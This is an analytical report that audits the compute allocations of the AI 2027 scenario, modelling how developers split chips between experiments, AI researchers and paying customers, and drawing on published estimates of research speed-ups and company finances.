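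The $23,000 figure comes from *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), which gives it as the upper end of what OpenAI's researchers spend in a day. The proportion of researchers who spend that much is invented for the table. A calculation for the whole company needs the average, which a few such users would pull well above the median. The total depends equally on the number of researchers, and the 1,000 used here is only a round number.

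List prices probably overstate the cost because they include OpenAI's profit, while the $50 billion is what OpenAI pays its suppliers. The profit does matter when estimating what OpenAI gives up by not selling the same capacity to customers.

The bottom row of the table is the least speculative of the upward adjustments. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, found that pace in recent data on researchers' use, again valued at list prices. Two more months of it would take the share of the budget used by 1,000 researchers from below Dean's 4% for 2026 to above his 6% for 2027. Growth that fast can't last long, because after four more doublings the same researchers would use more than a quarter of the budget. Because use has grown so quickly, the average for 2026 is far below the autumn figure, so Dean's 4% was probably too high for the year as a whole but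 could be about right for its last weeks.

The measure also leaves out any agents a developer might run that no single researcher directs. It counts only the AI that individual researchers use, while Dean's row includes both.

### How far research automation has come

Dean raises the shares for experiments and AI researchers because he expects AI to take over research work, so the increases make sense only if that happens. By late 2026 this automation was well under way. Working without help, OpenAI's agents finished 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the rate of March. They succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models. Udinmwen also reports OpenAI's view that humans are still central to AI development.

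In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work under human supervision in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate measures a share of work rather than spending, and Anthropic based it on ratings by its own models.

Using internal data from Anthropic, METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. This estimate includes progress from using more compute, which the research progress multiplier in *AI 2027* leaves out. If half of all progress normally comes from better algorithms, as *AI 2027* assumes, and compute kept growing at its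 usual rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Faster growth in compute would lower that number.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this situation, called "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". In its November 2 filing, the company warned that it might meet the definition imminently, as Rijo reports. Eight days later, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Faster research is also the company's commercial strategy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a plan to have AI improve itself, with Anthropic losing to its rivals if the plan fails. A company that believes this has a strong reason to increase the share of compute for research automation.

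Estimates of how much AI speeds up engineers vary more, and the AI Futures Project collected several in its 2026 update. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up in April 2026, up from 1.25 times about seven months earlier. A METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, but METR thought this was too low because developers who found AI useful were less willing to join an experiment that sometimes denied it to them. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the speed-up for all AI research labour at 1.7 times.

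Kokotajlo's estimate of a speed-up of 2 for coding lies between these. He expects the gain (the speed-up minus one) to double every five months, and he thinks AI could replace a company's coding staff at a speed-up of 20. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which would take a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

In the same update, the project estimates that events have moved at roughly 70% to 90% of the speed described in *AI 2027*. The scenario did well on coding automation in early 2026 but badly on its prediction that China would consolidate its AI companies by mid-2026. The speed-up of AI research was among the measures furthest behind schedule, which the authors now attribute partly to having overestimated it at the start of the story.

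This grading is not evidence for Dean's compute shares. The project's account of it doesn't cover how a developer divides its compute. For this round, the project also removed its predictions about compute in late 2025, which were already old, and left out the leading Chinese company's compute budget for lack of data. A score of 70% to 90% therefore mostly reflects capabilities, revenue and similar measures, and would have been the same if Dean had given customers half of OpenBrain's compute in 2025.

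The score helps in choosing which of Dean's columns to compare with the present. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, 19 months before November 2026. If events are moving at 75% of the scenario's speed, they have covered about 14 months of it and reached its June 2026. At 90%, they have reached its September. Both dates fall in Dean's 2026 column, which gives 6% of compute to experiments and 4% to research automation. At 75% speed, his first quarter of 2027, when experiments rise to 14%, would begin around August 2027.

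## Dividing compute between experiments and AI researchers: how much the pace depends on it

Dean gives 35% of OpenBrain's late-2027 compute to experiments and 6% to AI researchers, but doesn't calculate whether that division is best. A short equation shows what AI research would have to be like for it to be best, and how much progress OpenBrain would lose if it isn't.

### The best split

Suppose that

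research progress = L<sup>a</sup> × K<sup>b</sup>

where L is the compute that runs AI researchers, K is the compute for experiments, and a and b are their weights. If b is 0.5, doubling the experiment compute multiplies progress by 2<sup>0.5</sup> ≈ 1.4.

One more chip for AI researchers raises progress by a fraction a/L, and one more chip for experiments raises it by b/K. If the two fractions differ, the company can speed up by moving a chip to the use with the larger one. At the best split they are equal:

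a/L = b/K, so K/L = b/a

The best division depends only on the ratio of the weights, not on the size of the stock. If the weights sum to one, giving 35% to experiments and 6% to AI researchers is best when their weights are about 0.85 and 0.15.

Other estimates give experiments less weight. In a November 2025 newsletter collected in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill infer the weights from what companies pay. A company that divides its spending sensibly between compute and researchers spends on each in proportion to its weight. In 2024, OpenAI paid about $700 million in salaries, and its research compute cost $1 billion or $2 billion, depending on how it spread the cost over its accounts. Compute was therefore 59% or 74% of the two combined, and Ho and Whitfill use two-thirds. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the same 41% of OpenBrain's compute would divide into about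 27% for experiments and 14% for AI researchers.

Forethought's simulation weights experiments and AI researchers equally, which would give each half of the 41%, or about 20.5%. Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates also imply a fairly even split. They estimate that a company with a tenth of the compute would progress 40% as fast, which makes the weight of experiments about 0.4, and that 30 times as many researchers working in parallel would triple the pace, which makes the weight of labour about 0.32. The best division of the 41% would then be about 23% for experiments and 18% for AI researchers.

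Those two figures are weak evidence. The 40% started from a poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median answer was 60%. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered it because they expected frontier research to need more compute. They arrived at the tripling by brainstorming what the extra labour could do.

The table shows how research output would change if OpenBrain divided the 41% differently. Output at Dean's split is 1 in every column.

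| Experiments and AI researchers | Weights 0.85 and 0.15 | Weights 2/3 and 1/3 | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% and 6% (Dean's split) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 38% and 3% | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| 29% and 12% | 0.94 | 1.11 | 1.29 |
| 27.3% and 13.7% | 0.92 | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| 20.5% and 20.5% | 0.76 | 1.05 | 1.41 |

Doubling the number of AI researchers at the expense of experiments could therefore slow OpenBrain by 6% or speed it up by 29%. Cutting them to 3% would slow it in every column. Small errors near the best split reduce output only slightly. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, Dean's division loses only about a tenth of the possible output, although it gives AI researchers less than half the compute that the best split would.

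### Why the share for experiments might rise

With constant weights, the best split never changes, but Dean's ratio of experiments to AI researchers rises from 2.3 in the first quarter of 2027 to 5.8 in the fourth. To justify that, the equation needs the substitution parameter, ρ:

research progress = (a × (qL)<sup>ρ</sup> + b × K<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

Economists call this the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula. The new quantity q is the labour each chip supplies, which grows when better software lets the same chip run more AI researchers, or faster or more skilful ones. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes the simple one above. When ρ is negative, the scarcer input limits progress, and when ρ is positive, either input can largely replace the other.

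Setting the gains from the last chip equal again gives

K/L = (b/a)<sup>1/(1−ρ)</sup> × q<sup>−ρ/(1−ρ)</sup>

If ρ is −0.2, the last exponent is 0.2/1.2, or 1/6, so labour per chip has to grow 64-fold to double the best ratio of experiments to AI researchers. Dean's ratio rises 2.5-fold, which would require labour per chip to grow by 2.5<sup>6</sup>, or about 240-fold, within a year. The required growth is 25-fold if ρ is −0.4, and about 920-fold if ρ is −0.155, the AI Futures Model's median.

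Dean's figures account for only a small part of this. The tokens that OpenBrain's AI researchers write per H100e rise about 1.5-fold between the first and last quarters of 2027. The rest, about 160-fold if ρ is −0.2, would have to come from each token being worth more. That is conceivable in a scenario where the AI goes from matching the best coders to far surpassing every human. But the supplement gives no figure for the value of a token, so the 35% can't be derived from it.

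The calculation also assumes that each experiment needs as much compute as before. If better algorithms let a company run an experiment on fewer chips, q rises for experiments too, and the best ratio depends only on how much faster labour per chip grows than experiments per chip. If both grew 240-fold, the best split wouldn't change. Dean's shift therefore requires labour per chip to grow much faster than experiments per chip.

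The formula leaves out other complications as well:

- Researchers working side by side duplicate each other's work. In their estimate of the initial speed-up, Davidson and Houlden in effect use a weight of 0.3 for the number of AI researchers and 0.5 for experiments. The best division of the 41% is then about 26% for experiments and 15% for AI researchers.
- Specialised chips for running models would lose some of their value if OpenBrain moved them to experiments.
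- Better research taste makes each experiment more valuable, which is different from doing more hours of work.

### The dispute over bottlenecks

As well as affecting the choice of split, the value of ρ determines how much an enormous AI workforce can achieve with a fixed number of chips. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes sceptics arguing that chips will limit progress. The scenario's defenders answer that cleverer researchers use chips more efficiently, and the sceptics reply that finding those efficiencies takes experiments, which need chips.

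Writing for Epoch AI in 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett cited a study of American manufacturing by Oberfield and Raval, whose estimate of how well labour and capital replace each other corresponds to a ρ of −0.4. At that value, they argued, a software intelligence explosion would end before software had become ten times as efficient. They acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate of ρ for AI research itself.

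Davidson (2025) replied for the other side in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, calculating the highest pace that unlimited AI labour could reach if experiment compute stayed fixed. If labour and experiments start with equal weights, his formula reduces to 0.5<sup>1/ρ</sup>. The first and third columns of the table follow his calculation. The other columns apply the formula to a 900-fold increase in labour, the starting point of Forethought's simulation, and to experiments with a weight of 2/3.

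| ρ | Pace with 900 times the labour | Highest possible pace, equal weights | Highest possible pace, experiments weighted 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30× | No limit | No limit |
| −0.1 | 17× | 1,024× | 58× |
| −0.2 | 10× | 32× | 7.6× |
| −0.4 | 4.8× | 5.7× | 2.8× |
| −1 | 2× | 2× | 1.5× |

Davidson finds a limit below 10 implausible and a limit below 30 fairly implausible, so he thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He had talked to AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour, such as running smaller experiments, stopping failing ones early and optimising every piece of software. Most of these options have no equivalent in a washing-machine factory.

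Davidson also gives reasons to distrust estimates from manufacturing. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They measure the effect of more workers, but not of smarter or faster ones. Long-run estimates are also usually closer to zero than short-run ones, perhaps because companies need time to reorganise around a newly plentiful input. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise in days or weeks.

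Kokotajlo and Lifland illustrate the reorganisation with a company that gives 20% of its compute to its best team. They guess that giving that team all the compute would make its work only 1.5 times faster today, because chips would sit idle while people wrote code. If AI wrote the code almost instantly, the team could go about five times faster. In their estimate, temporarily concentrating compute gives a 1.5- to 3-fold speed-up, with smaller gains from experiments that use less compute, less waste and more informative designs.

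Even within Davidson's preferred range for ρ, −0.2 to 0, the choice of value matters early on, although he argues that the results are similar until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. With 900 times the labour, the formula gives a pace of 30 if ρ is 0 and 10 if ρ is −0.2. Davidson and Houlden's main equations then raise the pace to the power 0.6 to account for duplicated effort, which gives speed-ups of about 7.7 and 4. Three years of AI progress in one year takes a speed-up of about six, so the initial speed-up is enough if ρ is 0 but too small if ρ is −0.2.

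In a survey that Kokotajlo and Lifland cite, five current or former employees of frontier AI companies imagined the same situation, with 30 AI copies of each colleague all working 30 times as fast. They directly estimated the pace of overall AI progress, and their answers ranged from 1.5 to 20 times the current pace, with an average of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland double this average to convert it to software progress, and the result, 10, equals the formula's output for a ρ of −0.2. But ρ would be higher if some of the shortfall from 30 comes from duplicated effort. The survey can't settle whether it does, because it had only five respondents and their answers differed more than tenfold.

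### What counts as an experiment

In the comments on Davidson's post, Ryan Greenblatt objected to the formula itself. He estimated that compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while research labour had grown by three or four. He argued that if the two inputs were poor substitutes, labour should by now be so scarce that extra compute would be almost worthless. Companies should also have spent a smaller share of their budgets on chips as chips got cheaper, but that share grew.

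Greenblatt also imagined a company with OpenAI's chips, staffed by aliens who think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median one. This company would probably progress about ten times more slowly than OpenAI. It would be a strange coincidence if ability and speed mattered that much below the level of today's researchers and hardly at all above it.

Davidson accepted that this counts against the simple formula, but he thought a different version survived. If the useful unit is an experiment that uses 1% as much compute as training a frontier model, the number a company can run is

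number of experiments = 100 × total compute / compute of the frontier training run

Training runs have grown at least as fast as companies' total compute, so this number has probably fallen slightly over the past decade. Large experiments therefore never became abundant, which greatly weakens Greenblatt's objection. But Davidson's original post contains an argument against this version too. If large experiments had been the bottleneck, progress should have slowed as they became rarer, and it didn't.

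Whitfill and Wu tested both versions on what four AI companies bought up to 2024: DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. Chips became much cheaper over the period, while wages changed little. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages and a company then uses more than ten times as much of it per employee, the company is treating compute and employees as substitutes. If it uses less than ten times as much, they are complements, which work best together.

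They estimated the strength of this response, called the elasticity of substitution, by comparing compute per employee with the ratio of wages to compute prices, allowing for lasting differences between companies. The elasticity equals 1/(1 − ρ).

| Input measured as | Elasticity | Standard error, including uncertain data | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 2.58 | 0.68 | About 0.6 |
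| Near-frontier experiments | −0.10 | 0.30 | Far below zero |

In the first version, labour and compute replace each other easily. The best split would move towards AI researchers as they took less compute to run, so Dean's shift towards experiments would be in the wrong direction. The second estimate of the elasticity is slightly negative, which is impossible in the model, so it is most naturally read as near zero. Even at an elasticity of 0.5, two standard errors above the estimate, ρ would be −1 and unlimited labour could only double the pace.

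Whitfill and Wu prefer the second version and conclude that compute could be a major bottleneck, but the result doesn't change their views much. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they applied the ratio of research to training spending reported for OpenAI in 2024 to every company and year. In the second version, this assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments per company almost constant. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed.

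Other weaknesses affect both versions. The headcounts include sales and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. One commenter calculated that Whitfill and Wu's method puts OpenAI's 2024 research compute at about $30 million, when the company is known to have spent at least $1 billion. Whitfill and Wu replied that the error doesn't bias the result if it is unrelated to prices, but agreed that it should make readers less confident. They also treat every employee as equally skilled, so the data contain no evidence about workers who become smarter or faster.

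Better software lets the same chips run more experiments as well as more AI researchers, so progress can keep accelerating even if the two are strong complements. This point, raised in the exchange under Whitfill and Wu's article, matters more than either estimate. They agreed with it only for the first version, because in the second the gain cancels out unless the company stops making its models larger for a while.

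### Limits to working in parallel

A shortage of experiment compute is only one thing that could hold back a huge AI workforce. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that earlier models have wrongly assumed that research can absorb any number of workers at once. If every available engineer joined a team improving a robot factory, the factory's productivity still wouldn't double in ten minutes, because the team has to identify, install and test one improvement before it can build on it.

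Trammell calls the methods for dividing research and combining the results parallelisation technology, such as Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents. Useful research effort is then limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers and compute or the means of coordinating them. If coordination improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual conclusions hold. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but later. If it improves more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

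This gives OpenBrain a reason to limit both shares. More AI researchers than it can coordinate would repeat each other's work, which supports Dean's cap on research automation. More experiment compute lets OpenBrain run more experiments at once, but doesn't speed up experiments whose steps must happen in sequence. Past some point, chips would be worth more in training runs or serving customers than in running experiments or AI researchers. If OpenBrain runs nearly as many AI researchers as it can coordinate, it would do better with fewer, faster copies.

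*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds the compute that runs AI researchers, training data and the compute for training runs to the usual possible bottlenecks of human labour and experiments, but does not measure them. If better models need much more compute to do useful research, a fixed 6% for research automation could become the bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that a developer allocates labour and compute to produce as much research as possible, but it covers only how AI labour replaces human labour and leaves the division of compute among all its roles in research to later work.

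Better evidence would have to come from experiments. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, such as making a small language model train faster, to find the point at which extra agents mostly repeat work. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how many useful improvements they find. They would also test whether methods that work in small training runs keep working in large ones, which would help show whether experiments have to be near-frontier. They note that few organisations have enough compute to run that test at full scale.

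### Changing the total and changing the split

In the AI Futures Project's story, the Chinese developer DeepCent has 10% of the world's compute in August 2027, compared with OpenBrain's 20%, and advances at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips. American officials are also planning a forced merger that would raise OpenBrain's share to 50%, and the merger takes place in the slowdown ending.

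To compare these with changes in the split, the auditor also needs to know how much faster research goes when a company increases all its research compute. This can be expressed as an exponent, which is 1 if doubling the compute doubles the pace. Forethought's two methods give 0.6 and 0.8, and *Plan A*'s best guess implies about 0.78. The table shows the pace relative to OpenBrain at the end of 2027.

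| Change | Exponent 0.6 | Exponent 0.8 | Exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the compute, like DeepCent | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 2.5 times the compute, after the forced merger | 1.73 | 2.08 | 2.50 |
| All 13% of customers' compute moved to research | 1.18 | 1.25 | 1.32 |
| Research compute divided 27 to 14, if the weights are 2/3 and 1/3 | 1.07 | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| Research compute divided equally, if the weights are equal | 1.23 | 1.32 | 1.41 |

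DeepCent's half pace fits an exponent of 1, or an exponent of 0.8 if its weaker models explain the rest of the gap. The story supports the second reading, since AI speeds up research tenfold at DeepCent and 25-fold at OpenBrain. Both readings assume that the two companies divide their compute in similar ways, which the story doesn't specify.

The merger raises the pace far more than any change in the split. At an exponent of 0.8, it doubles the pace, while correcting a split of 35 to 6 adds 9%, or 32% if the weights are equal. OpenBrain couldn't match the merger by moving its own chips, because experiments and AI researchers already use 41% of its compute. They would need 2.5 times that, which is more than 100%.

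If these factors apply throughout the takeoff, they can be converted into time, because a company that gains 9% in speed would take 9% longer without the gain. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that going from a superhuman coder to superintelligence takes about a year. At an exponent of 0.8, correcting the split to 27 and 14 would save about a month, and the merger would save about six. A company with half the compute would need about nine months more.

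The substitution parameter, ρ, can move the dates by years. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that human researchers would need 95 years to get from an AI vastly better than the best AI researchers to superintelligence. They estimate that AI would speed up this work 250 to 2,000 times, cutting it to about two months. If ρ is −0.2 and the weights start out equal, the speedup can't exceed 32 times, and the same step takes about three years.

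They avoid that limit by assuming that AI also gets much better at choosing experiments. They surveyed eight current and former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind about how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the company's best employee instead of its median one. The median answer was about six times, with roughly half of the speedup coming from better judgement about experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that AI can improve on the best humans' judgement at least a thousandfold. Better judgement multiplies the value of every experiment, so ρ doesn't limit how much it can speed up research.

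*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* relies on the same mechanism. In its fastest simulated takeoffs, better research taste alone is usually enough to sustain the acceleration. The model gives a 26% chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence in under one year and a 43% chance in under three. Lifland raises the second figure to 60% in his own forecast, partly because AI could take over chip design and production, which the model leaves out.

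The weight of experiments also affects whether progress accelerates. If the stock of chips is fixed and experiments always need the same amount of compute, progress accelerates only if the returns to research exceed 1/a, where a is the weight of labour. That threshold is 2 with equal weights, 3 with Ho and Whitfill's weights and nearly 7 with the weights implied by Dean's split. Eth and Davidson's best guess for the returns, before any adjustment for fixed compute, was roughly 1 to 4. If the compute needed per experiment falls as fast as the compute needed per AI researcher, the threshold is 1 whatever the weights are.

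To see how much a scenario's dates could change, an auditor should therefore first check its assumptions about how much compute experiments need and how fast research taste grows, then its total compute, and finally how it divides compute between experiments and AI researchers.

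## Checking the share left for outside customers

Part of the compute that OpenBrain adds to experiments in 2027 comes from reducing the share that serves customers. Dean lowers this share from 33% in 2024 to 13% in the last quarter of 2027 because he expects OpenBrain to keep its best models for its own research. He still projects that the chips serving customers will grow about 27-fold, from 75,000 H100s in 2024 to 2 million H100e in 2027, which he calls roughly proportional to the revenue growth he expects.

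His revenue forecast grows somewhat faster, 35-fold, from $4 billion to $140 billion. The three-year mismatch looks small, but all of it arises in 2027, when customers' share of compute falls fastest.

### Revenue per chip-hour

An auditor can divide each year's revenue by the hours that chips spend serving customers. In 2024, customers get 33% of 250,000 H100e, or 82,500, and a year has 8,760 hours:

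$4 billion / (82,500 × 8,760) ≈ $5.50 per H100e-hour

In 2027 the stock and the share both change every quarter, so the calculation needs the average number of chips serving customers:

(1.4 + 1.71 + 2.16 + 1.95) / 4 ≈ 1.8 million H100e

$140 billion / (1.8 million × 8,760) ≈ $8.90 per H100e-hour

The table does this for each year and compares the result with the cost per chip in Dean's finance table. Gross margin here means the part of revenue left after paying for the compute that serves customers.

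| Year | Chips serving customers (H100e) | Revenue | Revenue per H100e-hour | Compute cost per H100e-hour | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 82,500 | $4 billion | $5.50 | $2.70 | 51% |
| 2025 | 300,000 | $14 billion | $5.30 | $1.80 | 66% |
| 2026 | 1.12 million | $45 billion | $4.60 | $1.10 | 75% |
| 2027 | 1.8 million | $140 billion | $8.90 | $1.10 | 88% |

Customers therefore have to pay almost twice as much per unit of compute in 2027 as in 2026, or about 2.5 times as much using the story's lower 2026 revenue figure of $35 billion. The end of 2027 is the hardest part to believe. If revenue grows at a steady rate through the year, it reaches about $51 billion in the fourth quarter, when customers have fewer chips than in the third. Revenue per H100e-hour then rises from about $8.10 in the third quarter to $11.90 in the fourth.

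If revenue per H100e-hour stayed at its 2026 level, OpenBrain would need 3.5 million H100e to earn $140 billion. That is 32% of its average stock, almost the same share as in 2024. With only the chips that Dean allocates to customers, it would earn about $73 billion, $27 billion less than its compute costs.

The tension probably comes from how Dean built the two forecasts. For revenue, he cites a projection by the forecasting company FutureSearch that OpenBrain could reach $100 billion by mid-2027. FutureSearch looked at how quickly the fastest companies had grown from $1 billion to $100 billion, then at which kinds of AI agent would sell and at what price. As Dean describes it, the projection doesn't start from the number of chips available to run those agents.

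### Whether revenue per chip could double

A chip can earn more by doing more work, so customers wouldn't have to pay twice as much for the same answer. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the capacity of its chips grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. If prices per token held steady, a similar gain in 2027 would supply nearly all the increase in earnings per chip that Dean's figures require.

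Prices may fall, because rivals also get more from their chips. Sacra's profile *Anthropic* reports that the company estimated its price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. In *Ways to think about token pricing*, Evans expects model makers to become low-margin suppliers of a commodity. In that case, customers would get most of the benefit of more efficient chips.

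A shortage of chips would push prices the other way. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing about 10-fold a year and the capacity to supply them 3.4-fold. Epoch calculates that all of Nvidia's newest chips together could run one large open model at 20 billion tokens per second for short requests, but only 500 million for requests with 128,000 tokens of input, which resemble long coding sessions. It estimates that software engineers who use AI daily would need 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second if they all used as much as engineers at Meta or Apple.

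Epoch AI calls the estimates highly uncertain, partly because nobody outside the companies knows the size of the models behind current demand. It expects a shortage to raise prices for the largest models while everyday users move to smaller ones. Evans thinks the shortage of early 2026 was temporary, because it came from sudden demand for one use, software development, and because a trillion dollars or more of new data centres is on the way.

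OpenBrain could also stop serving people who don't pay. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) cites reporting that OpenAI spent more than $8 billion running models for users in 2025, of which about $4.5 billion went to paying users. Without its free users, OpenAI would have earned nearly twice as much per unit of customer compute, but it would have lost its main form of advertising and the audience for the ads it has begun to sell.

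Anthropic's accounts suggest that revenue per unit of compute can rise this fast. In 2025, according to Epoch AI, the company earned $4.5 billion and spent an estimated $2.7 billion on compute for customers, which was 40% of its compute bill. It earned about $1.70 per dollar of customer compute. By the second quarter of 2026, its revenue was 2.08 times its entire compute and infrastructure expense. Anthropic doesn't publish how much of that expense went to serving customers, but if the share was below 62%, revenue per dollar of customer compute had at least doubled in about a year.

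The level Dean forecasts is harder to defend than the rate of increase. His 2027 figures imply $8.30 of revenue for each dollar of customer compute. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.72 times its compute expense, so it would have matched that ratio only if customers used no more than 21% of its compute. If customers used 28%, Dean's figure for 2026, Anthropic's gross margin that quarter would have been 84%. Sevilla and colleagues put OpenAI's 2025 margin at about 33% and describe 60% to 80% as typical of software companies.

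OpenAI earned $13.1 billion in 2025, close to the $14 billion Dean forecast, but it used a much larger share of its compute to do so than he expected. If 40% to 50% of its chips served customers, it earned roughly $2.80 to $3.50 per H100e-hour, well below his $5.30. A developer that started 2026 with half its compute serving customers and earned Dean's $45 billion would need to raise its revenue per H100e-hour 3.4-fold to reach his 2027 figure.

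### Research against sales

Dean's case for a falling share depends on how much research a developer gains for the sales it gives up, which can be roughly estimated from his last quarter. In that quarter, the customers' share falls by five percentage points, or 750,000 H100e. At the third quarter's revenue per chip-hour, those chips would have brought in about $13 billion over three months. If OpenBrain moved them all to experiments and AI researchers in their current ratio, research would go about 11% faster, assuming an exponent of 0.8. A company that expects the leader to win nearly everything might accept that loss. Anthropic seems to hold a version of this view, judging by Mowshowitz's reading of its stock market filing.

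A developer that gives up sales needs someone else to pay for its chips. In 2025, OpenAI's revenue exceeded its cost of running models by about $4 billion, but it spent about $15 billion on research and development, including staff. Investors covered the difference. Sevilla and colleagues think investors will keep doing so as long as revenue grows quickly, and compare OpenAI with Uber, which lost $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year. Campbell Hutcheson, whose work appears in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, likewise cites Anthropic's expansion to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, nearly five times the $27 billion that OpenBrain would be short in 2027 if its revenue per chip-hour stayed flat.

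The case against leaving customers a small share of compute begins with revenue, which has paid for developers' growth. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a loop in which better AI brings in revenue, revenue buys compute, and compute produces better AI. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at an annual rate of $105 billion by August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Those totals mix two accounting methods, because Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models on cloud platforms and OpenAI counts only its cut. A company that gives customers too little compute has to replace the lost revenue every year.

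Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses that Anthropic's spending is fixed while its customers can leave at any time. According to Sacra, Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due in the year after September 2026. Its cash, short-term investments and available credit came to $146.6 billion, which would cover about two years of payments at the first year's rate if it had no revenue and no other costs. Larger payments come later, with $447.5 billion due before 2031.

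Whether a company can neglect its customers therefore depends heavily on how long the race lasts. In *AI 2027*, the leading company goes from automated coding to superintelligence within a year. A company with Anthropic's reserves could neglect its customers for that long, but not if the same progress took five years.

Neglecting customers loses a developer more revenue when it has competitors. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken the base version of GPT-5 within three months of GPT-5's release, according to Sevilla and colleagues. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third, which Mowshowitz attributes partly to its models falling behind in practical quality. OpenBrain could keep its best model to itself and sell an inferior one, but only while that one beat what rivals were selling. Anthropic restricts one of its strongest models,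 Mythos 5.1, to trusted programmes, but it sells the same underlying model with different safeguards as Fable 5.1.

The chip shortage makes Dean's revenue per chip-hour easier to reach, since customers will pay more for scarce capacity, but it also raises the opportunity cost of every chip that a developer keeps for research. Epoch AI found that the hourly price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30% by May 2026, and attributed the rise mainly to purchases by Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) concluded that the industry wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand, even with the largest cloud companies investing nearly $700 billion that year.

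### How developers have moved chips

So far, developers short of compute have mostly moved it from one group of customers to another. According to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, as its coding assistant reached four million developers a week. The saving may have been modest, since Sevilla and colleagues estimate that Sora's videos cost OpenAI about $250 million in 2025, or 3% of what it spent running models that year.

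Anthropic rationed its service instead. It told subscribers they would use up their allowances faster at peak hours, and it stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. Neither company is known to have cut its customers' compute to give more to research. OpenAI's overall shift towards customers in 2025 was the opposite of what Dean forecast.

SpaceXAI went further in that direction when it rented chips to Anthropic. According to SpaceX's stock market filing, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity in Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, and either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. If the deal covered only the 300,000 H100e of Colossus 1, the price would be $5.70 per H100e-hour. The true price is lower because the deal includes part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may still be paying a large premium.

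The notice period also lets SpaceXAI take the chips back within three months if they become more valuable for research. Anthropic would then lose compute that it counts in its own budget, however it had planned to divide that budget.

Outsiders can see how a developer divides its compute more easily than they can see who decides, but Anthropic's filing gives some indication of who has the final word there. By Mowshowitz's reading, a special class of shares will let the founders largely run the company indefinitely, so new shareholders who preferred sales to research probably couldn't force a change. Customers and suppliers would still have some influence, because the company needs revenue to meet its commitments.

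### Compute that a developer can't reassign

Cloud companies operate some of the chips that run a developer's models, though budget tables count every chip as movable. Companies can buy access to Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and to OpenAI's models through Microsoft. The cloud company runs the model on its own chips and shares the revenue with the developer. Epoch AI notes that the developer may have no operational control over this capacity and so can't switch it to research. Estimates of the developer's total compute vary by around 10% to 25% depending on how an analyst counts this capacity.

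The two companies' contracts lead to different budgets:

| | OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud | Claude on cloud platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the chips | Microsoft | Anthropic |
| Revenue the developer records | 20% of sales before 2026, and none after an April 2026 renegotiation | All sales, with the cloud company's cut as an expense |
| Size | Up to about 25% on top of OpenAI's own compute | About 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025 |

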